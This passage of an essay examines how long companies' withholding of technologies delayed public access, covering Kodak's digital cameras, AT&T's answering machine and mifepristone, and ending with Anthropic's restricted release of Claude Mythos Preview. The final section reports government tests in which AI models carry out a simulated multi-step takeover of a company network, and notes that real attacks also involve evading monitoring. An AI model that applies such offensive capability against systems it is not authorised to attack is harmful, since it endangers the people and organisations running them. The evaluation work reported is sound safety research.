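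There was no comparable taboo against driver assistance. Carmakers had sold cruise control for decades, and each new feature looked like an improvement to a familiar product. Companies could also buy important parts from suppliers. Tesla's first Autopilot used a camera system from Mobileye, an Israeli company that sold to many manufacturers. Tesla could use Autopilot to sell expensive cars to the public, whereas Clearview's early customers were mostly police forces that preferred to keep their methods quiet.

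American law also treated the two products differently. Carmakers did not need federal approval before selling a driver-assistance system, and regulators usually intervened only after crashes. A company that collected faceprints in Illinois without consent risked a lawsuit from the first day, even if nobody had misused the data. If Google had released its face search in 2011, it might soon have had to withdraw the product in Illinois, so the six-year gap may overstate how much longer Americans could have used it.

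## Kodak and the digital camera

Poor technology explains part of the wait for face search and may explain nearly all of the wait for digital cameras. People usually blame Eastman Kodak, the American company that dominated photographic film. In their account, Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975, realised that it threatened film and suppressed it, and rivals later ruined the company with their own digital cameras. IPWatchdog's *The Rise and Fall of the Company that Invented Digital Cameras* blames a "stubborn refusal" to support the invention.

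Kodak sold cameras cheaply and made its money on film, where its gross margin was nearly 70%, according to IPWatchdog. Photocritic International, citing a Harvard case study, reports that Kodak had 90% of American film sales and 85% of camera sales in the mid-1970s. A camera that needed no film threatened this business more directly than a chatbot threatened Google's search advertising.

### Sasson's prototype

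Steven Sasson, an electrical engineer, joined Kodak in 1973. His boss asked him to find out whether the charge-coupled device, or CCD, was good for anything. A CCD is a chip that converts the light falling on each point of its surface into an electrical signal. Sasson mounted one behind a lens from a bin of used movie-camera parts, and by December 1975 he had a working camera the size of a toaster. PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera* and Digitalkameramuseum's *1975 Kodak Prototype* both quote his descriptions of how it worked:

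- The chip captured a picture in a twentieth of a second, as a grid of 100 by 100 points, or pixels.
- A converter turned each pixel into one of 16 shades of grey. The whole picture took up 5,000 bytes.
- The camera copied the picture from temporary memory to a cassette tape, which took about 23 seconds.
- A separate machine read the tape and displayed the picture on a television.

Sasson first photographed a technician, Joy Marshall. Her dark hair came out well, but her face was unrecognisable because he had wired some connections in the wrong order, which scrambled the greys. Marshall said the result needed work and walked away.

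In 1976 Sasson demonstrated the camera to Kodak managers in a series of meetings. He told PetaPixel that they asked why anyone would want to take pictures this way when nothing was wrong with ordinary photography, rather than how the camera worked. People liked prints, which they could keep in albums, and a television showed far less detail than a print. The managers also disliked the word "digital", which sounded remote and risky, so Sasson called his invention an "electronic still camera" in the patent that Kodak received in 1978.

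The managers also asked when ordinary people might buy such a camera. Kodak's research laboratories told Sasson that he would need 2 million pixels to match the worst colour film format on sale. That was 200 times as many as he had, or between seven and eight doublings. If the capacity of a chip doubles every two years, this takes about 15 years. Sasson told the managers 15 to 20 years, and later called the forecast lucky.

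Kodak's 1975 digital camera was not ready to sell. Its pictures were tiny, black and white, and visible only on a television. Kodak also continued to develop the technology. For these reasons, the fact-checking site Snopes rates the popular story a mixture of truth and error, and the evidence here does not support the claim that Kodak buried a finished product.

### Kodak's digital investments

In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) tested the idea that Kodak failed because it ignored digital technology. They interviewed 27 people who had helped make Kodak's decisions, including Sasson and a former chief executive. The interviewees had spent an average of 24 years at the company. To guard against faulty or self-serving memories, Vinokurova and Kapoor compared the interviews with annual reports from 1958 to 2006, regulatory filings, executives'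 speeches, technical reports and press coverage. They then built a timeline of 24 major decisions between 1972 and 2007.

They found that Kodak's forecasters were predicting by 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. From the early 1980s, Kodak spent a third of its research budget on digital technology. It announced the first sensor with more than a million pixels (a *megapixel*) in 1986, and it sold dozens of digital products:

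| Year | Kodak product | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Equipment for storing, printing and transmitting electronic pictures | Businesses and news organisations |
| About 1987 | Stationary megapixel camera, $11,500 to $18,000 | Scientists and manufacturers |
| 1991 | Professional Digital Camera System (DCS), $20,000 to $25,000 | Mainly news photographers |
| 1992 | Photo CD, which stored scanned film pictures on a disc | Consumers |
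| 1994 | QuickTake 100, which Apple sold for $749 | Consumers |

Some of this equipment was ahead of its time. In 1989 CBS News used a Kodak transmitter to send pictures from Tiananmen Square over telephone lines after the Chinese government blocked satellite video.

Vinokurova and Kapoor offer three explanations for why Kodak failed anyway. Film was so profitable that every new business looked disappointing beside it. Nobody knew when consumers would want digital cameras or how to make money from them. And film sales kept growing through most of the 1990s, which made film look safer than it was. Kodak therefore moved from one plan to another. It bought a drug company, Sterling, for $5.1 billion in 1988 and sold it off six years later. In the mid-1990s its executives tried to sell Kodak itself to companies including Xerox, Intel and Hewlett-Packard.

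*The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a later article in the *Business History Review*, adds more on Kodak's ventures into copiers and drugs. It draws on contemporary news reports, analysts' notes and speeches in Kodak's archive. It too describes a company that spent heavily on new businesses but never found one to replace film.

*Festschrift*, a history of Kodak's research laboratories, is closer to the popular account. It blames a conservative management that kept betting on film and responded slowly to new opportunities, and traces this attitude to Kodak's founder, George Eastman, who worried about colour photography around 1910 and wanted to "control the alternatives". But the paper is based on research from 1985 and mostly covers the laboratory's early decades, so it is better evidence of Kodak's habits than of its decisions about digital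 cameras.

Vinokurova and Kapoor's interviewees had reputations to defend, and former managers may prefer to be remembered as unlucky rather than short-sighted. But the products and research spending are documented, and they show that Kodak did not ignore digital photography. Even so, a company can invest in a technology for decades and still hold back a particular camera.

### The unsold camera of 1989

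The best evidence that Kodak held back comes from 1989, when Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a digital version of the single-lens reflex camera that most professional photographers used. It had 1.2 megapixels, compressed its pictures and stored them on memory cards. BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* describes it as good enough to sell and reports that Kodak decided not to manufacture it, apparently because it feared losing film sales.

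According to a New York Times report quoted by Snopes, Kodak's marketing department told Sasson that the company could sell his camera but would not, because the camera would reduce film sales. This remark fits the 1989 camera much better than the 1975 one, which Kodak could not have sold.

Other Kodak engineers had to be careful about film too. In *The Electro-Optic Camera*, McGarvey describes leading the design of a megapixel camera for a US government customer in 1987 and 1988. His team built four smaller cameras in 1989 to interest other government buyers. They called the new model an "Imaging Accessory" to make it sound less threatening to the film business, according to the companion page *The Hawkeye II Integrated Imaging Accessory*.

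Vinokurova and Kapoor also found that managers worried about film. They quote the laboratory's founding director, who in the 1950s told researchers working on photocopiers that he hated to see them do it because their results would help others replace film. The popular story is therefore right about one of Kodak's motives, but that motive doesn't show that Kodak had the power to delay digital cameras.

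McGarvey's account also shows that a working camera could be far from practical. The 1989 model ran on two lithium cells that cost about $30 each and could not be recharged. Its memory held four full-resolution pictures and had separate batteries, which lasted about a day. If they ran out, the pictures were lost. McGarvey's team assumed that a product for sale would need a new design.

### What other companies released

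Most of Kodak's rivals were large companies, though Dycam was small. Sony made consumer electronics and had no film business to protect. Canon and Nikon made cameras but not film. Fuji, like Kodak, made film.

Sony showed the first of these cameras, the Mavica, to reporters in Tokyo in August 1981. It had about 280,000 pixels and stored 50 pictures on a small floppy disk, each as a still frame of video. Sony estimated a price of $660, but the Mavica cost $4,000 when it went on sale in the United States in 1987. By then, Sony had turned its attention from consumers to businesses.

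The delay let Canon get to market first, in July 1986, with a 380,000-pixel camera for $2,595. The viewer needed to see the pictures on a screen cost another $2,695. *Popular Photography* compared prints from Canon's system to pictures on cheap newsprint.

Fully digital cameras followed a few years later. According to Fstoppers' *7 Digital Photography ‘Firsts’ That Changed Everything (And You've Never Heard Of)*, Dycam put the first one on sale in the United States in 1990, and Fuji had released digital cameras before then. Casio's QV-10, a consumer camera with a screen on the back, came out in 1995.

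Sony's experience is strong evidence against the idea that Kodak's caution kept digital cameras from consumers. Sony had a strong incentive to replace film, had publicly announced its plans, and was good at making small electronic products cheaply, yet it could not sell consumers an attractive camera in the 1980s. Fuji's experience supports the same conclusion. It released digital cameras early despite having a film business to protect, and they did not catch on either.

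Sony's announcement also put pressure on Kodak. In *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History*, Marsh reports that Kodak restarted its work on digital cameras after seeing the Mavica. After 1981, Kodak could not expect to control the technology, regardless of how much time it had lost since 1976.

### Sensors, batteries and computers

Kodak had a sensor with more than half of Sasson's 2 million pixels by 1986, several years earlier than his forecast implied. Price was the larger obstacle. In the 1980s, 80% of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and their pictures were as good as those a digital camera with more than 2 megapixels would have taken.

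| Year | Camera | Megapixels | Price | Price per megapixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Canon RC-701 | 0.38 | $2,595 | About $6,800 |
| 1991 | Kodak DCS | 1.3 | $20,000 to $25,000 | $15,400 to $19,200 |
| 1994 | Apple QuickTake 100 | 0.3 | $749 | About $2,500 |
| 2002 | Kodak DCS Pro 14n | 14 | $4,995 | About $360 |

The price per megapixel was higher in 1991 than in 1986 because the DCS was a specialist product with a much larger sensor. Cheap cameras still took poor pictures in 1994. Apple sold about 40,000 QuickTakes, was disappointed with the sales, and dropped the line within a few years. Vinokurova and Kapoor give the QuickTake's resolution as 0.1 megapixels, but the table uses the figure of 640 by 480 pixels from IEEE Spectrum's *Digital Photography*.

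Even a cheap, sharp camera would have been awkward to use. Vinokurova and Kapoor list several other parts of the system that had to improve first:

- **Power.** Some early cameras needed ten AA batteries for 70 pictures. Better rechargeable batteries later raised the number to 300.
- **Storage and processing.** High-resolution pictures were too big for most home computers until memory grew, processors became faster and engineers developed ways to compress the files.
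- **Printing.** In 1996 a Canon inkjet printer could take ten minutes to print one large colour photograph, and the ink was expensive.

Kodak could not have fixed most of these problems by releasing a camera. Computer companies improved memory and processors for their own reasons, and few people would have bought a home computer in 1980 to look at photographs. Kodak did have some influence on sensors and compression, where it was among the leaders.

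The timing of demand also suggests that components were the main obstacle, rather than Kodak's reluctance. According to Sasson, sensors began to gain about a million pixels a year in 1997 and 1998. Consumer sales took off in the late 1990s, and annual sales of digital cameras caught up with those of film cameras in 2002. If Kodak's reluctance had been the main obstacle, sales should have risen when Kodak began pushing consumer cameras in the mid-1990s. They did not, and Kodak lost $440 million on its digital businesses in 1997, the year its chief executive had expected them to break even.

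### What the delay cost the public

Kodak probably caused no delay by holding back its 1975 prototype. If the company had put it on sale, the public would have had an expensive machine that took worse pictures than a toy camera.

An indirect delay is harder to rule out. If Kodak had assigned hundreds of engineers to the problem in 1976, it might have built a megapixel sensor before 1986, and rivals might have hurried to match it. But consumers would still have had to wait for affordable sensors, home computers and printers. The delay to consumer cameras was probably a year or two at most, and may have been close to zero.

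The 1989 camera is different because some professionals would have wanted it. Kodak launched the DCS, which had about the same resolution, in May 1991, so holding back delayed such a camera by roughly two years at most. The delay was shorter if the prototype needed more work before Kodak could manufacture it. The delay may have been longer for a self-contained camera. The DCS came with a 5-kilogram storage unit that the photographer carried on a shoulder strap, according to IEEE Spectrum, whereas the 1989 camera used memory cards. Kodak's next model, the DCS 200, was available with a built-in hard disk in 1992.

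This delay affected few people. Kodak sold 974 of the original DCS cameras between 1991 and 1994 and, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Kodak DCS 200 (1992)*, 3,240 of its successor between 1992 and 1994. The buyers included news photographers, who could send a picture to an editor without developing film. Several thousand cameras was a tiny market for a company of Kodak's size.

Kodak could have made professionals wait much longer for a digital camera if it had kept refusing to sell one. McGarvey says no other company sold a digital single-lens reflex until Nikon's D1 in 1999, but Fstoppers reports that Nikon and Fuji released one together in 1995, and that Canon's camera that year was a rebranded Kodak. Going by the 1995 date, Kodak led its rivals by about four years. If it had also shelved the DCS, photographers might have waited six years from the 1989 prototype instead of two, or longer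 if Kodak's launch prompted Nikon and Fuji to hurry.

The 1978 patent could in principle have given Kodak more control. Kodak later required other digital camera makers to buy licences for its patents, which brought in money but left those companies free to compete.

### What it cost Kodak

Kodak employed 145,300 people in 1988. Its shares approached $80 in 1999 but had fallen to 78 cents by September 2011, four months before it filed for bankruptcy. Photocritic International argues that Kodak "could have owned" digital photography, and Sasson told PetaPixel that a different approach could have led to a different outcome.

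An earlier start in digital cameras would probably not have been enough. Kodak had the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005. Its consumer digital cameras had become profitable in the second half of 2003, but the profits were far too small to replace those from film. Film customers paid Kodak for every new roll and set of prints, while a digital camera buyer might not spend anything more with the company for years.

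Holding back the 1989 camera may have cost Kodak little, since its professional digital cameras had still not made a profit by 2002. Kodak lost more on other attempts to prepare for the end of film. It sold what remained of Sterling's drug business for less than $3 billion, and it and four Japanese companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a new film format that consumers did not want. Its last large investment, in home printers, ran short of cash while Kodak was also paying to close its film factories.

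Fuji and Kodak spent similar shares of their sales on research, and both faced the collapse in film and moved into pharmaceuticals. Fuji also moved into cosmetics. Fuji survived, which suggests that Kodak's fate depended more on how well it built other businesses than on when it released a camera.

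## Magnetic recording and mifepristone: restraint backed by control

Other companies could build digital cameras without Kodak's consent, so its reluctance barely delayed them. AT&T and the French drug company Roussel Uclaf had much more power over their rivals. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, and kept answering machines from its customers for about 16 years after its own engineers built one. Roussel Uclaf kept the abortion drug mifepristone out of the United States for almost six years after France approved it in 1988, and American doctors could not prescribe it until 2000.

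### The machine at Bell Laboratories

A magnetic recorder turns sound into an electric current, which magnetises a moving wire or tape. When the wire or tape passes a coil again, it recreates the current and so the sound. The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen built the first one, the telegraphone, in 1898. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), a history of the invention, estimates that the American company formed to make it sold no more than 170 machines. The company was badly run, and Poulsen's team never found a reliable way to record calls that passed through more than one exchange.

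AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, began funding work on magnetic recording in 1930 and gave the job to the engineer Clarence Hickman. Hickman recalled in a 1978 letter, published in *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999), that the telegraphone's wire had to move at about six feet per second. He replaced it with a thin tape an eighth of an inch wide, which gave better sound at nine inches per second. A one-minute message therefore needed 45 feet of tape instead of 360 feet of wire.

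By 1934 Hickman had a working answering machine about six feet tall. For six months that year, callers to Bell Laboratories heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. *AT&T's Response*, an online history, says the engineers later built a fairly small, self-contained version.

### Why AT&T held back

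The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook and the managers' memoranda in the Bell archives and described them in a 1993 article, "Suppressing Innovation". *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004), a legal study of suppressed technologies, summarises his findings. The managers feared that people would use the telephone less if they thought someone might be recording them. Companies might stop negotiating by phone, and callers might stop discussing anything illegal or immoral. Wiretapping was legal at the time, so customers were already worried about privacy.

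Communications of the ACM reports that AT&T thought about two-thirds of calls were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious. Smithsonian magazine gives a figure of up to a third of AT&T's business, but attributes it to the telegraphone's American seller, which had reason to exaggerate its rival's fears. Neither figure measures how many callers would have hung up.

The memoranda are better evidence of motive than the later interviews in the Google and Kodak cases, because managers wrote them for one another at the time. They also contain less dramatic reasons for holding back. AT&T wanted to control everything connected to its lines and worried that expanding into radio or film would attract antitrust lawsuits.

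In *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, Wu writes that AT&T ordered the research to stop and concealed it. The 60 years end when Clark found the notebook, long after customers could get an answering machine. The secrecy was also incomplete, because Bell engineers published technical work on magnetic tape in the 1930s.

### The ban on attachments

AT&T could not have kept answering machines from the public just by shelving its own, because other companies had sold machines based on the phonograph in the United States since the early 1920s. According to *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections*, AT&T's opposition confined those machines to the private telephone systems of large firms.

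AT&T enforced its opposition through its *tariff*, the prices and conditions a telephone company files with its regulators. The tariff prohibited customers from attaching any device the telephone company had not supplied. It prohibited even devices that worked by induction, picking up a telephone's signals through their magnetic field without touching a wire. The company could cut off service to customers who disobeyed.

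Few customers could switch to another telephone company. AT&T still controlled about 85% of American telephones in 1967, according to a commissioner's statement in *Amendment of Part 64 of the Commission's Rules* (1967) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone calls between states.

From 1936 AT&T offered businesses a reliable but expensive alternative, forwarding their calls to a switchboard where operators took messages.

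Regulators and courts took more than 20 years to loosen the ban:

| Year | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | FCC ruling on call recorders | Customers could attach a recorder if it beeped regularly |
| 1951 | California ruling on the Tele-Magnet answering machine | The ban stayed in force |
| 1956 | Federal appeals court ruling on the Hush-A-Phone | AT&T could not forbid a harmless attachment |
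| 1968 | FCC ruling on the Carterfone | The FCC struck down the general ban |

The 1947 ruling allowed what AT&T's managers had feared most, the recording of telephone calls, but people kept using the telephone. The beep at least warned callers that they were being recorded.

Makers of answering machines still had to fight the ban, and two of them complained to the FCC in July 1949, according to History of Computer Communications. Morton reports in *Answering Machines* that AT&T's local companies began leasing the machines to businesses in 1950. The model AT&T introduced in 1951 used two phonograph turntables, according to Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000). AT&T had dropped its objection to answering machines but still wasn't using Hickman's tape.

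### The Tele-Magnet

The Tele-Magnet, a magnetic answering machine that recorded on wire, was on sale in California by about 1950, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 46237* (1951). *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* is therefore wrong that no one offered Americans such a machine until 1953. When the telephone rang, a coil detected the signal, an arm lifted the receiver, and a loudspeaker played a greeting into the mouthpiece. The caller then had about 35 seconds to leave a message. The distributor had sold 38 machines in the state when the local telephone company, part of AT&T's system, told users they were breaking its rules.

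At the hearing, the machine failed to rewind its wire properly, but two others correctly recorded test messages from the officials. An AT&T engineer who had tested several machines testified that the wire sometimes broke, room noise could drown out a message, and many calls from other exchanges were hard to understand. The commission dismissed the complaint because it considered the machine impractical, without deciding whether the ban was reasonable.

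The engineer worked for the company that wanted to keep the machine out, but the broken wires and the failed demonstration suggest that the faults were real. The ban may have caused some of them. He explained that the Tele-Magnet had to amplify incoming speech heavily, which added noise. Wiring the machine directly to the line would probably have given it a stronger signal, but AT&T did not allow that either.

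### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. Its maker, which had sold more than 125,000 since 1921, complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC ruled against the company seven years later.

In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*, Bazelon (1956) wrote the appeals court's opinion reversing the FCC. The telephone companies had accepted that customers could cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice much as the Hush-a-Phone did. The court saw no reason to forbid a device that left the hand free to write. It held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

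AT&T changed its tariff in 1957 but still banned devices that connected its network to other communications equipment. One of these was the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio. An operator placed the handset in a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the telephone caller spoke. Thomas Carter's company sold 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, mostly to dealers and distributors.

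AT&T argued that it could not guarantee good service unless it controlled every part of the system, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. Johnson (1968) answered in the FCC's decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, that AT&T could set technical standards and exclude devices that failed them. The FCC struck down the ban because it treated harmless and harmful devices alike, and declared that the ban had been unlawful from the start.

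Even this did not give answering machines free access to the network. The FCC still let AT&T bar customers from supplying their own equipment for signalling to the network. History of Computer Communications reports that in 1974 a manufacturer called Phonemate was still disputing AT&T's demand that its battery-powered answering machine use a special connecting device. These devices were expensive, according to Invention & Technology.

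### Where AT&T's control ended

AT&T had no such power over recording that did not involve a telephone, or over other countries. German engineers developed magnetically coated plastic tape, which replaced steel. Funk, in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, traces this change to improvements in several industries, including a coating method that came from attempts to attach gold foil to cigarettes. The German government used tape players to support mass rallies in the 1930s.

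The US government paid the Armour Research Foundation and the Brush Development Company to develop magnetic recorders for the military during the Second World War. German tape technology arrived after the war. The singer Bing Crosby, who had left radio in 1944 because he was tired of performing live, returned in 1947 with a show he could record in advance. Ampex became the leading manufacturer. It concentrated on selling recorders to radio stations, which did not need AT&T's permission to record a singer in a studio.

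AT&T may have slowed magnetic recording as a whole by wasting an early lead. Outside companies, including Dictaphone, had asked it to make magnetic recorders. But it is hard to say how much time was lost, because Hickman's metal tape was not the kind that later succeeded, and Bell might not have found the better kind. Clark (1993) attributes the slow growth of American magnetic recording to social and economic factors.

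### How much of the delay AT&T caused

Bell Laboratories had a prototype answering machine in 1934, and AT&T's local companies began leasing answering machines in 1950. If turning the prototype into a product had taken three years, businesses could have had one in 1937, so AT&T's policy delayed it by about 13 years. The war would have limited sales for some of that time but would not have changed the date of the first sale.

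Most of this delay came from the ban on attachments. If AT&T had shelved Hickman's machine but allowed other companies' devices, businesses could have connected a phonograph machine straight away. Some might have done so in the 1920s, which would make the ban's effect longer than 13 years. Morton reports that Europeans used answering machines widely while AT&T was keeping them out of the United States. He gives no sales figures, but their wide use suggests that the machines were good enough for many customers.

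Answering machines did not become common in ordinary homes until the 1980s, and the ban explains much less of that delay. The best models still cost $800 to $900 in the early 1970s, after Carterfone. Cheaper electronics brought the average price below $100 by 1986, and sales quadrupled in four years. AT&T's connecting devices added to the cost and trouble, but most households would probably not have bought a machine in 1950 even if AT&T had welcomed it. People also needed time to get used to talking to a machine.

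### Mifepristone

Roussel Uclaf's chemists first made mifepristone (RU-486) in 1980. It blocks progesterone, a hormone the body needs to continue a pregnancy. A patient takes it early in pregnancy, then takes a second drug that makes the uterus contract.

France approved mifepristone in September 1988. A month later Roussel suspended sales because of protests. Two days after that, the health minister, Claude Évin, ordered the company to resume them, calling the drug "the moral property of women". The state owned about a third of Roussel and could have given another manufacturer the right to make the drug.

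American opponents of abortion believed that it ended a human life, and some threatened to boycott Roussel's German parent company, Hoechst, over mifepristone. Supporters of abortion rights pressed the companies to release the drug so that American women would have an alternative to surgery. Hoechst sold many other products in the United States and had far more to lose from a boycott than it could expect to earn from mifepristone. Its chief executive, Wolfgang Hilger, also personally opposed abortion.

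Roussel did not apply to sell the drug in the United States or let anyone else do so until the 1990s. In 1993 President Bill Clinton asked his officials to encourage its testing. After negotiations, Roussel gave the American patent rights, without charge, to the Population Council, a non-profit research organisation in New York, in May 1994. The Council later licensed the drug to Danco Laboratories, a small company with no other products for opponents to boycott.

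### What kept other companies out

Mifepristone was harder to sell in the United States than to make. Chinese manufacturers produced their own version, and Abortion Rights Mobilization, an American campaign group, had chemists make a small supply for research, but neither could sell it there.

Roussel's patent prohibited others from making or selling the drug in the United States without its permission, even if they had worked out the chemistry themselves. A company also needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires evidence from clinical trials that a drug is safe and effective. Roussel had years of results from European patients. A rival without access to those results would have had to run more trials of its own, and the patent could still have kept it from selling the drug.

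The US government added its own restriction to Roussel's in 1989, when the FDA told customs officers to stop people bringing mifepristone into the country for their own use. In 1992 officials seized the pills of a pregnant woman, Leona Benten, who had brought them from Britain to challenge the policy. The Supreme Court refused to order their return.

By the mid-1990s, some doctors were using a partial substitute for mifepristone that combined methotrexate, a cancer drug already on sale, with misoprostol, an ulcer drug. The combination often took longer to work than mifepristone. Surgical abortion was also available in many places, so the delay affected only one method of abortion.

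### How the 12 years divide

| Period | Length | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988 to May 1994 | 5 years 8 months | Roussel and Hoechst withheld the drug and its patent |
| May 1994 to March 1996 | 1 year 10 months | The Population Council ran an American trial and prepared its application |
| March to September 1996 | 6 months | The FDA reviewed the evidence |
| September 1996 to September 2000 | 4 years | Danco and the Council needed a manufacturer and final FDA approval |

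The Council's trial included about 2,100 women. In September 1996 the FDA said it could approve the drug once it had more information about manufacturing and labelling. A Hungarian company had agreed to make the drug but withdrew in 1997, and Danco eventually used a Chinese factory. Business disputes and discussions with the FDA about which doctors could prescribe the drug took up more time.

The FDA's first favourable decision came 28 months after the Council acquired the rights. At that speed, Roussel could have reached the same point by January 1991 if it had been willing. Roussel also had a factory, so it could probably have avoided most of the four-year search for a manufacturer. On this estimate, its restraint caused a delay of almost ten years.

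This estimate may be too high, because the American government was hostile to the drug before 1993. If Roussel had been willing but had waited for Clinton to take office before starting the trial, it could have had a favourable decision around May 1995, about five years before the actual approval. The estimate is therefore five to ten years. It also counts some of the later manufacturing trouble as a result of Roussel's restraint, since the company gave away the patent but would not supply the American market itself.

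Competition came slowly after approval. The FDA approved the first generic version only in 2019, although the original patent dated from 1983 and could not have protected the drug for long after 2000. The need for approval, the special rules on prescribing, the small market and the continuing controversy probably all discouraged other companies.

### What control adds to a lead

AT&T and Roussel each controlled a chokepoint, so they could keep a product off the American market even after others had learned to make it. In the formula for expected delay, they pushed the rivals' rate of release towards zero. A technical lead alone does not give a company that power, and no one had it over face search.

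How long control can last depends partly on its source. A patent applies even to a company that invents the same thing independently, but it expires and only covers the countries that granted it. AT&T's network gave it power over inventions it had not made or patented, and that power had no expiry date. Roussel did not own the drug approval process and had to satisfy the FDA like everyone else, but the requirement still protected its position by making the company slow and expensive to replace.

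Companies can also use several kinds of control at once. Saunders and Levine describe how in 1926 AT&T obtained exclusive rights to other companies' patents on two-way radio telephones, and argue that it then suppressed the technology for more than 40 years. They reviewed about 40 reported cases of suppression and thought suppression was more likely in markets with few competitors, but lacked the data to confirm this. They also didn't check whether the products had appeared elsewhere, so we can't tell from their cases how long suppression usually lasts.

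Governments can end this kind of delay without waiting for a rival to catch up. Saunders and Levine suggest compulsory licensing, in which the state makes a patent owner let others use an invention. The possibility of losing its exclusive rights gave Roussel a reason to obey Évin within two days. American regulators could have opened AT&T's network at any point in the dispute, but almost 20 years passed between the Hush-A-Phone complaint and the Carterfone decision.

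## Claude Mythos Preview and the time to comparable models

Anthropic had only a technical lead when it withheld an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it expected other developers to catch up. Unlike AT&T and Roussel, it controlled no chokepoint. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner never allowed. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

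### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, together with a programme for sharing it with defenders. *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use. It also promised $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

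Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not sell the model generally because attackers could have used it to find unknown flaws and exploit known, unpatched ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) said a general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough not to hinder legitimate security work. To the company's knowledge, no developer had built them. Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, to the project's first 50 or so, and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

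A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its next model in this class. Anthropic had not solved the problem of precision. Fable's safeguards blocked or limited the model's work in risky areas, while vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Within days, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable both models. It later restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the government's approval. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company was selling newer versions of both, but still offered Mythos only to vetted customers. The price had fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens.

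OpenAI made a similar distinction when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### A simulated attack on a company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

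In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

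OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, and Willison (2026) noted on the 30th that, unlike Mythos Preview, it was generally available. Customers used it through OpenAI, which kept the weights and could refuse requests or close accounts. By this measure, the public had access to a hosted model equal to the first version of Mythos Preview no more than 23 days after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview.

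Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while partners received a much stronger one. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into an index. On this index, the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some older tests had hidden this difference because both models scored near the maximum.

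By the summer, rival hosted models had matched the partners' version on the simulated attack. On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to publish for download, had completed it once.

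| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 | Partners received a stronger version |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | The public, through OpenAI |
| Best closed model in the July count | 7 | The public, through its developer |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | Anyone with the hardware, from 27 July |

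Ten attempts are too few for a precise ranking. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three successes and six could be luck. The average number of steps is more informative. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17, much closer to the average for Opus 4.6 than to that for any version of Mythos Preview.

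### Why a matching score is not enough

A rival model can match Mythos Preview on this test and still be a poor substitute for it. Someone attacking a real company must first get into its network, and then usually has to avoid security staff and monitoring software. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The same doubt applies to every other model that has completed the attack.

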